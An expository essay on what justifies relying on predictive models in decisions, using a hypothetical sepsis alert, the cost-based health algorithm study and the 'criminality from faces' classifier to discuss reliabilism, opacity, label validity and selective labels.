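# What justifies relying on a predictive model: epistemic standards for data-driven decisions and clinical AI

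## What has to be justified when a model informs a decision

A predictive model is a rule, learned from records of past cases, that gives a new case a score, a class or a probability. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will deteriorate, and banks use them to screen applications for credit. Often the model only informs a decision. *2-Step Agent* (2026) starts from this arrangement, in which a model trained on past data forecasts an outcome and a person considers the forecast when choosing what to do.

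A person who relies on a model's forecast can seldom check it at the time, because the outcome lies in the future and the calculation may be too large for anyone to follow. Philosophers, statisticians and doctors disagree about what would justify relying on it anyway, partly because they are asking different questions. Some ask whether a belief is well founded, others whether a treatment is right for a patient or whether a hospital should install the tool. The debate is most developed for clinical AI, and hospital examples help to separate these questions.

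### A sepsis alert

A hypothetical hospital uses a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool scores 10,000 admissions, and 700 of those patients later develop sepsis. The model outputs a probability, and a separate decision rule turns it into an action by alerting a nurse whenever the predicted risk reaches 10%.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
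| Alert | 420 | 1,395 | 1,815 |
| No alert | 280 | 7,905 | 8,185 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

The rule catches 420 of the 700 sepsis cases and misses 280. Of its 1,815 alerts, 23% are correct. Since 7% of all admissions develop sepsis, an alert roughly triples a patient's estimated probability of sepsis, while the absence of an alert lowers it to about 3%.

Suppose a nurse receives an alert for a patient whose predicted risk is 14%. She is hardly justified in believing that the patient will develop sepsis, since 77% of alerts are false alarms. Under Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism (1979), a belief is justified only if the process that caused it yields mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that the required majority is vague but must exceed one half, presumably by a good deal. Predicting sepsis from every alert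 falls short of that standard. But the nurse can have excellent grounds for believing that the patient's risk is about 14%, if about 14 in every 100 patients with this score develop sepsis. We cannot tell from the table whether they do, because its 23% is an average over every patient at or above the threshold.

Even if the 14% is well founded, the nurse still has to decide what to do. A blood test costs little, so a 14% chance of sepsis may be ample reason to order one, but it may be no reason to start an antibiotic in a patient with a dangerous allergy to it. She or the doctor also needs to know how much an antibiotic would lower this patient's risk. The score alone cannot show this if the tool is what *2-Step Agent* calls treatment-naive, meaning that the treatment under consideration is not among the model's inputs.

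Even if the staff also respond sensibly to every alert, the hospital may have no good case for running the tool. The doctors may already have suspected sepsis in nearly all of the 420 patients whom the rule caught, in which case the tool contributed little besides 1,395 interruptions. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend the use of opaque tools in medicine, but they deny that reliability justifies using a tool "in all cases and for all purposes". They write that a reliable algorithm might still influence experts' decisions for the worse, or leave a health system less resilient because its staff no longer get proper training.

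A hospital that adopts a model also commits to relying on it over time. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a commentary on that article, imagine a tool that rightly treats a patient's postcode as a sign of severe cancer because a toxic factory stands nearby. Five years later the factory has closed, the extra risk has gone, and the tool overstates the severity of cancers in that district. They also warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a decision aid is. A hospital that adopts the sepsis tool takes on both risks, while a nurse deciding about one patient tonight faces a narrower question.

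A hospital may also be right to run the tool while a nurse is right to ignore a particular alert, for example because she can see that someone typed the temperature wrongly. Philosophers call such information a defeater. It removes or weakens the justification for a belief in one case without changing the tool's general record.

### Epistemic and practical justification

Philosophers use "epistemic justification" to mean good enough grounds for holding something true. Practical justification means good enough grounds for acting, and it requires justified beliefs as well as values and a view of the options. Practical considerations can also bear on belief. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*, a person has prudential reasons to believe that a close friend is a decent fellow, while the evidence favours withholding judgement.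 Only the evidence bears on epistemic justification, which has to do with truth.

Durán and Jongsma base their defence of black boxes on this difference. They argue that a doctor can have a justified belief in the result of a tool whose workings nobody can follow, provided that the tool is reliable. Durán calls this view computational reliabilism. But they consider such a belief "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on the result. In their sepsis example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of late-onset infection in a preterm baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety. Others, also for safety, would wait for the first symptoms, because they think the side effects of antibiotics are worth accepting only when an infection is confirmed. The doctors have the same prediction and follow the same principle, and the data can support either choice.

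Véliz and colleagues agree and give a plainer example. A black-box diagnosis may justify a clinician's belief that a patient has cancer, but that belief alone does not justify giving chemotherapy. The patient might prefer to stay out of hospital even if chemotherapy would add months of life.

Values enter the sepsis rule through the choice of threshold. Let *B* be the good done by an alert for a patient who will develop sepsis, and *H* the harm done by an alert for a patient who will not. At a predicted risk *p*, an alert is worth raising when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. A threshold of 10% therefore suits a hospital for which *B* is nine times *H*, and which would accept, at the margin, nine false alarms to catch one more case. A hospital with fewer nurses might consider each false alarm more harmful and set the threshold at 20%, where the ratio is four to one, even if it agreed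 with the first hospital about every patient's risk.

Véliz and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of justification can be neatly separated. A diagnostic algorithm may look purely epistemic and still encode a view of what counts as a healthy or normal body. The problem is greater when a tool recommends treatments. If a black box recommends chemotherapy, neither doctor nor patient can tell whether the recommendation rests on a judgement about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth. Véliz and colleagues think this may undermine patient autonomy and informed consent.

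Durán and Jongsma consider a version of this worry, in which a tool ranks treatments by added lifespan for a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. They blame the lack of choice rather than opacity, and propose that tools list several suitable treatments and that patients learn the risks of each. Their proposal is good but incomplete, because the list would still be ordered by lifespan and the patient needs to know that. To tell her, the developer must disclose what the model ranks treatments by and why, but nobody has to explain the model's computation. The hospital can likewise disclose its 10% threshold without being able to explain any individual score.

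In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma concede that the weight such tools should carry in treatment decisions is "still an open question". They ask that physicians at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the quality of the input data. In *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, Lang reads them as allowing a clinic to use a black box if physicians' expertise and patients' autonomy temper its authority.

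Durán and Jongsma hold that a physician is not morally justified in giving a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise argues that moral justification requires epistemic justification, because an unreliable model will almost inevitably fail demands of fairness or legitimacy. Before acting, a doctor needs a justified belief about the size of the risk and about what the test or treatment would do. Neither claim can mean that the doctor must also believe the patient has sepsis, since doctors reasonably test for conditions that the patient probably does not have.

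### Whether the believer must have the grounds

If the nurse is justified in believing that the risk is about 14%, is that because the tool is in fact reliable, or because of something she knows about it? Epistemologists have debated the general version of this question for decades.

Externalism is the view that justification can depend on facts the believer isn't aware of, especially whether the process that produced the belief is reliable. A pupil dips litmus paper into a liquid, sees it turn red and concludes that the liquid is acidic. The conclusion is very likely true, because litmus paper rarely turns red unless the liquid is acidic. For an externalist, this connection helps justify the conclusion, even if the pupil could never discover it by reflection.

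Internalism is the view that only factors within the believer's own perspective can justify a belief. On the version that matters most here, the believer must have access to the grounds. Someone who expects a company's shares to fall because Karen said so needs a reason for thinking Karen a good guide to share prices. If he knows nothing of Karen's record, then her record, however splendid, does not help him. (A rival version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* calls mentalist, ties justification to the believer's mental life and leaves open whether all of it is accessible.)

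Laurence BonJour challenged externalism in 1980 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most readers feel that this belief is unjustified, although the process that produced it never errs. Internalism has trouble explaining how small children know that it is sunny, or how grandmothers know that they have hands, when few of them could produce an argument. Internalists reply that experience and memory supply good reasons even to people who never cite them.

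Internalists and externalists can disagree about the sepsis tool in the same way. Suppose the tool is accurate on one ward, but nobody has ever checked it and the staff follow it out of habit. On another ward, the staff have read a thorough and favourable validation study, but new laboratory equipment has since made the tool's predictions unreliable and no one has noticed. An externalist who looks only at reliability would consider the first ward's staff justified in relying on the tool, while an internalist would consider the second ward's staff justified.

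Few people would want to be a patient on either ward, and a hospital need not choose between them. An externalist may hold that justification requires some internal condition as well as reliability. Goldman himself distinguished epistemology's theoretical aim of saying what justification is from its regulative aim of advising people how to improve their beliefs. A correct definition of justification can be useless as advice on choosing a tool, so even a hospital that accepts externalism in theory has to look for evidence that the tool is reliable. Someone must have that evidence, though it need not be the patient. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* observes that testing a model takes statistical and computational expertise that ordinary people cannot reasonably be expected to have, and assigns the task to developers and decision-making authorities.

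### Opacity

For much of the history of science, a person could, at least in principle, follow the reasoning that led to a result. Humphreys (2009) argued in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that computers had ended this. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time exactly when that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", and *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys was writing about simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce, but philosophers now apply the definition to machine learning.

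A process is opaque in this sense to a particular person. A credit model may be opaque to the applicant only because the bank will not explain it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls that case shallow and distinguishes it from systems that their own analysts do not understand and systems that no analyst could understand. Which elements count as relevant also depends on the person. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to state.

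The definition matters here because a user can know an opaque model's track record without being able to follow its steps. With a paper scorecard on which a nurse adds up points for fever, pulse and blood pressure, she can do both, so the internalist and the externalist may both be content. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2019) rewrite Humphreys's definition so that a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps of the *justification*. If they are right, the user of an opaque tool lacks what an internalist might be expected to demand, and externalism looks like the only way to justify believing the output.

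*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes justification through transparency as internal to the algorithm, since it depends on what one can show about the algorithm's workings. In the older debate about internalism, "internal" meant internal to the believer. A nurse who has read a sound validation study can cite and examine her grounds for relying on the model, even though they lie wholly outside the computation. An internalist could accept those grounds, so anyone who insists that she also see inside the model needs a further argument.

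Medicine sometimes uses treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors gave aspirin, for example, long before anyone understood its mechanism. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) discusses London's 2019 proposal to treat opaque models the same way, by relying on methods with a record of establishing reliable results. Véliz and colleagues answer that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, whereas many algorithms change as new data come in, and that an algorithm's makers decide how it works. Müller adds that someone who asks why an application was rejected usually wants reasons that would justify the decision, and a causal account of the computation might not contain any.

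People who write about data-driven decisions have accordingly asked for quite different things before anyone relies on a tool. Applied to the sepsis alert, their requirements answer these questions:

| Requirement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A valid target | Does the model predict what the doctor needs to know, or only something that the records happen to contain? |
| Reliability | Does the tool tend to give correct outputs in the conditions of use, and does that justify believing one of them? |
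| Measured performance | How often is the tool right, for which patients, and do figures from elsewhere hold at this hospital? |
| Evidence of better decisions | Do patients fare better when the staff receive alerts than when they do not? |
| Access to how the model reached an output | Must the nurse know what produced this patient's score, and can an explanation method report it faithfully? |
| Reasons for the recommendation | Can the staff understand why the recommended step is correct for this patient, whatever produced it? |
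| An open record | Can outsiders inspect how the developer built and tested the tool, and how the hospital monitors it? |

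## Whether the model predicts what the decision depends on

A hospital that wants to predict sepsis has only indirect records of it to train a model on, such as billing codes, laboratory results and antibiotic orders. The developer must choose one of these, or a combination, as the label, which is the recorded quantity the model predicts. The label stands in for the target, which is what the doctor wants to know. If the label is a billing code, a predicted risk of 14% means a 14% chance that someone will enter that code. A nurse who reads it as a 14% chance of sepsis is assuming that the code accurately records who has sepsis.

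Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, call a predictive algorithm valid when it predicts what people think it predicts. They hold that using one in a high-stakes decision is justified only if it meets at least three conditions: validity, value alignment and reliability. Value alignment means that the system's goals and behaviour comply with the values of the people concerned, such as fairness and privacy. They call an algorithm reliable when its outputs stay consistent across users, occasions and conditions. "Stability" is a less confusing name for this, since reliabilists call a process reliable when it mostly gives true results.

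Coston and colleagues put validity first because the other checks depend on it. Suppose a court wants to know whether a tool that predicts reoffending treats Black and White defendants alike. Developers often train such tools on re-arrests, and racial disparities in arrests exist even for crimes that the two groups commit at similar rates. An auditor who compares the tool's predictions with re-arrest records learns how evenly it predicts arrests, but very little about how evenly it predicts reoffending. Checking that the tool is stable doesn't establish validity either, because a tool can give the same wrong answer every time.

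Before anyone can assess whether a model is valid for a health programme, someone has to make a value judgement about whether the programme exists to relieve illness or to save money, because a model that is valid for one purpose may be invalid for the other.

### Kinds of validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence, and Coston and colleagues borrow their vocabulary. Face, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity are all aspects of construct validity, which concerns whether a measure captures what its designer meant it to capture. Internal and external validity come from experimental research. For the sepsis tool, they raise these questions:

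| Kind | Question for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|
| Face | Does the label look like sepsis at all? Infection with failing organs does, and fever alone does not. |
| Convergent | Do the billing codes agree with the diagnoses that specialists reach after reading the full notes? |
| Discriminant | Do scores pick out sepsis, or do they rise just as much after any major operation? |
| Predictive | Do patients with high scores later need intensive care more often? |
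| Internal | At the hospital that supplied the data, does the score rest on credible risk factors, or on the fact that a doctor had already ordered a test for sepsis? |
| External | Do the findings hold at other hospitals and in later years? |

Face validity can only rule a label out. Convergent validity is stronger evidence, but it requires a second measure, which may share the faults of the first, as when specialists read notes that omit the same symptoms. *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* presents a model for older people in Japan and assesses it with a standard checklist for prediction models. It reports great concern about the outcome, because the study used a single computerised test battery instead of a diagnosis agreed by clinicians.

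As an example of predictive validity, Coston and colleagues cite a tool that scores reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. This is good evidence that the score is connected with harm, though the connection might be weaker in some kinds of family than in others.

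*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether a model has discriminant validity, meaning it predicts its intended target better than an outcome it should not be predicting. The test calibrates a finished model's scores separately to each outcome and compares the errors. The model fails unless its error on the target is significantly smaller. Passing doesn't establish validity, since the model could still predict a different unintended outcome better than the target.

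### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. They use commercial algorithms to find these patients, and the industry estimates that such algorithms are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one, using its inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

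At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the following year's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues point to discrimination by doctors, distrust of the health system and barriers that come with poverty as likely reasons. Because less money went to equally sick Black patients, an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate their need.

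To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
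| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models' predictions were highly correlated, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. A developer who checked only convergent validity would probably have accepted all three labels, even though the choice of label could nearly double the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

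The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own. By one measure, Black patients there had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index of cost and health cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. (The study's best-known estimate, that the Black share of automatically identified patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. It swaps healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups are equally ill at the threshold, and no new label produced it.)

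*Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that proxy outcomes in cardiology, like cost, may record who gets care rather than who is ill.

### A classifier for "criminality"

Health need exists, even if cost measures it badly, but in 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a classifier for a target that may not exist. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang 2016) describes how they gathered identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects from public notices, and a city police department supplied the pictures of the other 400. The photographs of the 1,126 "non-criminals" came from the internet. The best of four classifiers reached an AUC of 0.954, which means that, given a random photograph from each set, it would give the "criminal" the higher score about 95% of the time.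 (Its accuracy was 89.5%; Durán misreads the AUC as 95% accuracy.) Wu and Zhang concluded that their results established "the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

The AUC supports only the claim that the classifier could separate these two sets of photographs. Wu and Zhang defended that claim well. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the classifier had not merely memorised its examples. But the sets might differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the men's facial structure. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that any difference between police-supplied photographs and pictures from the web coincides perfectly with the label. Wu and Zhang cropped the images and added noise to mask traces of particular cameras, and accuracy stayed at 77%, so cameras are probably not the whole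 explanation. Social class could be part of it. Most of the non-criminals' pictures were taken for the websites of organisations such as law firms, and Wu and Zhang concede that performance would probably drop if they could control for socioeconomic status.

The label records whom the police wanted or a court convicted, so even a real difference in faces would not show criminality. If courts are more likely to convict men with a certain look, a classifier could predict convictions very well by detecting that look. Wu and Zhang later called their use of convictions as ground truth "a serious oversight". *When Machine Learning Is Facially Invalid* (2018) adds that prison itself may age people or change their usual expressions.

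Bowyer and colleagues doubt that any label would be adequate. They imagine photographs of one man taken before he ever thinks of committing a crime, after he plans one, after he commits it, during his sentence and after his release, and ask which should be labeled "criminal". Any answer implies either that he was born with a criminal's face or that planning a crime, committing it or being convicted changed his face.

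So the classifier's ability to separate these labelled photographs doesn't show that faces reveal criminality. Durán concludes more broadly that high predictive accuracy does not justify believing an output. The example doesn't establish this, because nobody had measured how accurately the classifier predicts criminality. It leaves open whether high accuracy at that task would justify belief.

Wu and Zhang also warn against concluding that a man is a criminal because he tests positive. They calculate that a man who tests positive has a 4.39% chance of being a criminal, assuming that China's crime rate is 0.36% and that 89% of criminals and 7% of other men test positive. They strongly oppose any practical use of the method.

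### Why held-out data cannot expose a wrong label

Developers usually test a finished model on records kept out of training. This can show that the model has memorised its examples, but it cannot reveal bad labels, because the labels on the held-out records were produced in the same way. Partnership on AI's *Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment of Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools* separates accuracy, which compares a model's answers with the answers in the data, from validity, which also depends on how people collected the data and what they infer from it.

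Suppose a yes-or-no label matches the target in 90% of cases, and a model matches the label in 90% of cases. The model may then match the target in anywhere from 80% of cases, if its errors and the label's errors fall on different patients, to 100%, if they fall on the same ones. Held-out data cannot show where in this range the model lies. If doctors regularly overlook sepsis in old people without a fever, a model that gives such patients low scores will be counted as correct on every patient whose sepsis was missed.

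*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites Gruber and colleagues, who showed that training on error-prone labels biases a model even when the errors follow no pattern from one individual to the next. To discover a bad label, someone has to measure the target better in at least a sample of cases, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with laboratory results.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Records often contain outcomes only for people whom someone chose to test, treat, release or lend to. Statisticians call these outcomes selective labels. A bank learns whether applicants default only if it approves their loans, and a hospital learns the result of a blood test only if a doctor orders it.

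Suppose 1,000 patients have identical recorded readings. Doctors test the 200 who look worst and find sepsis in 60. Sepsis goes undetected in 40 of the 800 others, so the true risk is 10%. A model trained only on the tested patients will predict 30%, and a model trained on all 1,000, with the untested patients labeled healthy, will predict 6%. Each will look well calibrated on held-out records compiled in the same way.

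The records of tested patients give *P*(sepsis | readings, tested), while the doctor needs *P*(sepsis | readings). The two are equal only if, among patients with the same readings, the decision to test is unrelated to whether they have sepsis. That is unlikely, since doctors order tests partly because they notice things the readings leave out.

Coston and colleagues describe several remedies. If the data include everything that influenced both the testing and the outcome, a statistician can estimate performance for the whole population. If they don't, it may help to find something that affects who gets tested but has no other connection with who is ill, such as which doctor was on duty. Failing that, the statistician can calculate upper and lower bounds on the risk. The hospital could also test a random sample of the patients doctors would have left untested, which costs more but needs fewer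 assumptions.

Some missing outcomes can never be known. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines models that predict neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, and finds that there may be no principled way to choose among methods for filling in the missing labels. A developer may have to choose arbitrarily, and a model trained on the resulting labels can reproduce past doctors' mistaken decisions in its predictions.

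A label may also record what staff did rather than what was wrong with the patient. *Optimizing Intubation Prediction in Pneumonia Patients*, a review of models that predict which patients will need a breathing tube, notes that the decision to ventilate depends on staffing and local protocols as well as the patient's condition. During pandemic surges, doctors changed their thresholds for ventilation because ventilators were scarce. A model trained on data from those months may have learned patterns caused by the shortage as well as by the disease.

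Coston and colleagues suggest that a team start by writing down what it would ask an oracle who knew the future. For the sepsis tool, the question might be "Will this patient develop sepsis in the next day if we do nothing more?" The question includes "if we do nothing more" because treatment can prevent the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. The team then lists the outcomes its records contain, when staff observe them, and for which patients they are likely to differ from the oracle's answer.

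### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, think such problems serious enough to put a whole class of tools under suspicion. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and deciding about that individual on the basis of the prediction. The sepsis alert fits the definition loosely, since a nurse makes the final decision. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

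1. Developers justify these tools by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
2. To build one, a developer must choose a label, gather past data, fit a model and attach a decision to its output.
3. These steps give rise to seven flaws. Good predictions may lead to bad decisions. The label departs from the target. The training data differ from the cases the tool will meet. Social outcomes are hard to predict. Performance differs between groups. Proper appeals use up the time that the tool was meant to save. People change their behaviour to get a better score.
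4. Developers cannot easily remove the flaws by redesign without losing what made the approach attractive.
5. The flaws undermine the claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.
6. Such a tool is therefore illegitimate by default, and its developer has to show why using it would not be harmful.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible applications and studied eight. They report concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. But they chose those eight for the seriousness of the decisions and the reach of the tools, so we can't infer from them how common the flaws are in general.

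Wang and colleagues' weakest claim is that redesign cannot easily remove the flaws. One of their eight cases is the algorithm that predicted cost, and changing its label removed 84% of the measured excess without altering the rest of the system. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases "are fixable". Wang and colleagues could answer that thousands of excess conditions remained and that the new index is also a stand-in for need. Both points are true, but the objection then depends on the size of the mismatch, and a hospital could reasonably accept a small one.

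The case for placing the burden of proof on developers still holds despite this weakness, because it requires only that the flaws be serious and fairly common and that developers be better placed than patients to detect them. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues' thesis is that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". The evidence about accuracy, fairness and efficiency bears directly on that thesis, but calling a tool illegitimate also requires a premise about what developers owe the people it affects.

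### Are the alternatives any better?

A defender of these tools can reply that every measurement uses a proxy. Wang and colleagues answer that social scientists mostly use proxies to study groups, and that a mismatch between the proxy and its target does more damage in decisions about individuals. That distinction holds for random errors, which affect a single patient but tend to cancel out in a group average. It doesn't hold for systematic errors like those of the cost label, which remain in the average.

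Doctors also routinely apply proxies to individual patients. For example, they use glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure of recent sugar levels, to judge how well a patient's diabetes is controlled. They have good reason to rely on it because long-term studies connect it with mortality. A developer who wants to use a proxy label needs similar evidence, including evidence about the groups for whom the proxy is most likely to fail.

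Simple formulas are an alternative to both machine learning and a doctor's intuition, so a defender who argues that human judgement relies on worse proxies may be comparing the model with only one of the alternatives. Wang and colleagues grant that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, but they note that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand often match machine learning in accuracy.

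*Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* (Morse) reports that Optum, which makes the cost-based algorithm, called the conclusions of Obermeyer and colleagues "misleading" because health systems use much besides cost to select patients. At the hospital in the study, 19.2% of the patients who actually enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is well within chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. The doctors' extra information thus corrected little of the bias. These figures don't show how the doctors would have chosen without the algorithm, because its scores determined which patients they were asked to consider.

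A model may also do better than experts if its labels don't depend on their judgment. Wang and colleagues observe that when doctors label medical images, they mark any disease they can't see as absent, so a model trained on those labels won't learn to detect it. A model trained on how the patients' disease later developed might learn to detect disease that the doctors can't see.

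## Reliability as a ground for believing an output

Suppose a hospital has decided that its model should predict from X-rays whether an injured wrist is fractured. The model's labels come from CT scans, which show many fractures that X-rays miss. A doctor sees no fracture on an X-ray, but the model predicts one. She can't follow its computation. If she is justified in believing the prediction anyway, the most likely ground is that the model is usually right.

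### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek build on Goldman's process reliabilism and borrow his example of an espresso machine. A good cup raises the chance that the next one will be good if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine produced it by luck.

Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations. If a person *S* believes a result *p* at time *t* because of *m*, and *m* is a reliable computer simulation, then *S* is justified in believing *p* at *t*. This does not require *S* to survey the steps of *m*, so *S* can be justified even if *m* is opaque.

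For Goldman, someone who learns algebra from a reliable textbook has justified beliefs whether or not anyone has shown the textbook to be reliable. Durán and Formanek think this leaves out much of what scientists do, including the great effort they put into testing their simulations and arguing about the tests. So they let a researcher believe a result because the simulation is reliable, but anyone who calls a *test* of the simulation reliable must give reasons. Those reasons can fail too. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods segregate may start by placing people at random, and nobody can trust its results if the random-number generator produces a pattern. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

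They name four sources of reliability. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation checks how well the results match the world for the intended use. Robustness analysis compares models with different structures to see whether they give the same result. In one example, two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when cases would peak, though the one that tracked whole populations had 5% to 10% more people infected than the one that tracked individuals. The agreement suggests that the predicted timing does not depend on the structure of either model. But both simulations started from identical conditions, so a mistake in those conditions would have affected both.

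Another source is the record of which techniques have worked or failed in earlier programs. The last source is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. Climate scientists still have to rely on it where they lack the data for validation.

### Two definitions of justified belief

Durán and Jongsma brought the theory into medicine, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning in general. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán offers two rival definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output:

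- *Through transparency:* someone shows, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path.
- *Through reliability:* a reliable algorithmic system generated the output. Such a system gives true outputs most of the time, and to achieve this its makers must have designed, coded and maintained it in accordance with a range of reliability indicators.

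The first definition is weaker than a defender of transparency should accept. Someone who knows exactly how a broken calculator got 5 from 2 + 2 meets both of its conditions. A sensible defender would add that the process that produced the output must be a good one. Durán mentions a fuller version, which also requires knowledge of the patterns in the world that the algorithm tracks, but leaves it out of the formal comparison.

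The second definition combines two things that do not always occur together. A careless team might produce a fracture model that is nearly always right. Careful labelling helps to *make* a model reliable, while a validation study gives people evidence about its reliability without changing the model. Durán leaves open whether indicators have some reliability-conferring property or are only a means of conferring reliability. Indicators matter to a doctor deciding what to believe because they are evidence of reliability.

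Durán sorts the indicators into three types. Applied to the fracture model, they might look like this:

| Type | Evidence that the fracture model is reliable | What this evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | It does well on X-rays kept out of training, on blurred images and on other scanners. | The labels may be wrong. |
| Scientific practice | Radiologists defined what counts as a fracture, and the training images include children, whose growth plates can look like breaks. | A well-designed model may still perform badly. |
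| Acceptance and testing by communities | Independent trials, published criticism and hospital audits have found few serious faults. | A community may accept a tool because of its marketing. |

Durán holds that no single type of indicator is enough. Wu and Zhang's "criminality" classifier, for instance, scored well on technical measures but had no connection with any theory of crime. Indicators can also count against a tool's reliability. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, its operators weren't trained to understand them, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

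BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers for drugs, is Durán's main positive example. It used a map of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Doctors then warned that the drug might make patients with weak immune systems more vulnerable to other viruses, and the system's users accepted that limit. The example illustrates how scientific debate can narrow the range of cases in which people rely on a tool. But it is poor evidence that the system is reliable, because one good suggestion does not establish a tendency to make good ones.

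The third type of indicator also picks up faults other than failures of reliability. Durán cites a failure of validity involving a model of pneumonia risk that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The scores were statistically accurate and reflected differences in care, but doctors interpreted them as if everyone received the same care.

### Which cases fix the rate of success

In the sepsis example, a nurse receives an alert and believes that the patient will develop sepsis. We can describe how the nurse formed this belief as "believing whatever the tool outputs", which is right 83% of the time because the tool classed 8,325 of 10,000 patients correctly, or as "believing an alert", which is right 23% of the time. Whether the belief looks justified therefore depends on which description we use, a difficulty epistemologists call the generality problem.

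The nurse knows that there was an alert, so she could use the rate for all alerts. She also knows that the patient is 81, takes steroids and came in at night, and the rate may differ for each of these groups and for every combination of them. Choosing which group's rate to use is known as the reference-class problem.

A broad class of cases can hide important differences, but narrowing it may leave too few cases to estimate reliability. Suppose the fracture model correctly classifies 92% of 2,000 adult wrists and 28 of 40 children's wrists. The children's rate is 70%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. These cases are still enough to show that the adult rate does not apply to children. The model is also right about all three toddlers who arrived in plaster casts, but three cases are almost no evidence of its reliability for that group. The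 narrowest class contains only the patient, and its success rate is either 0% or 100%.

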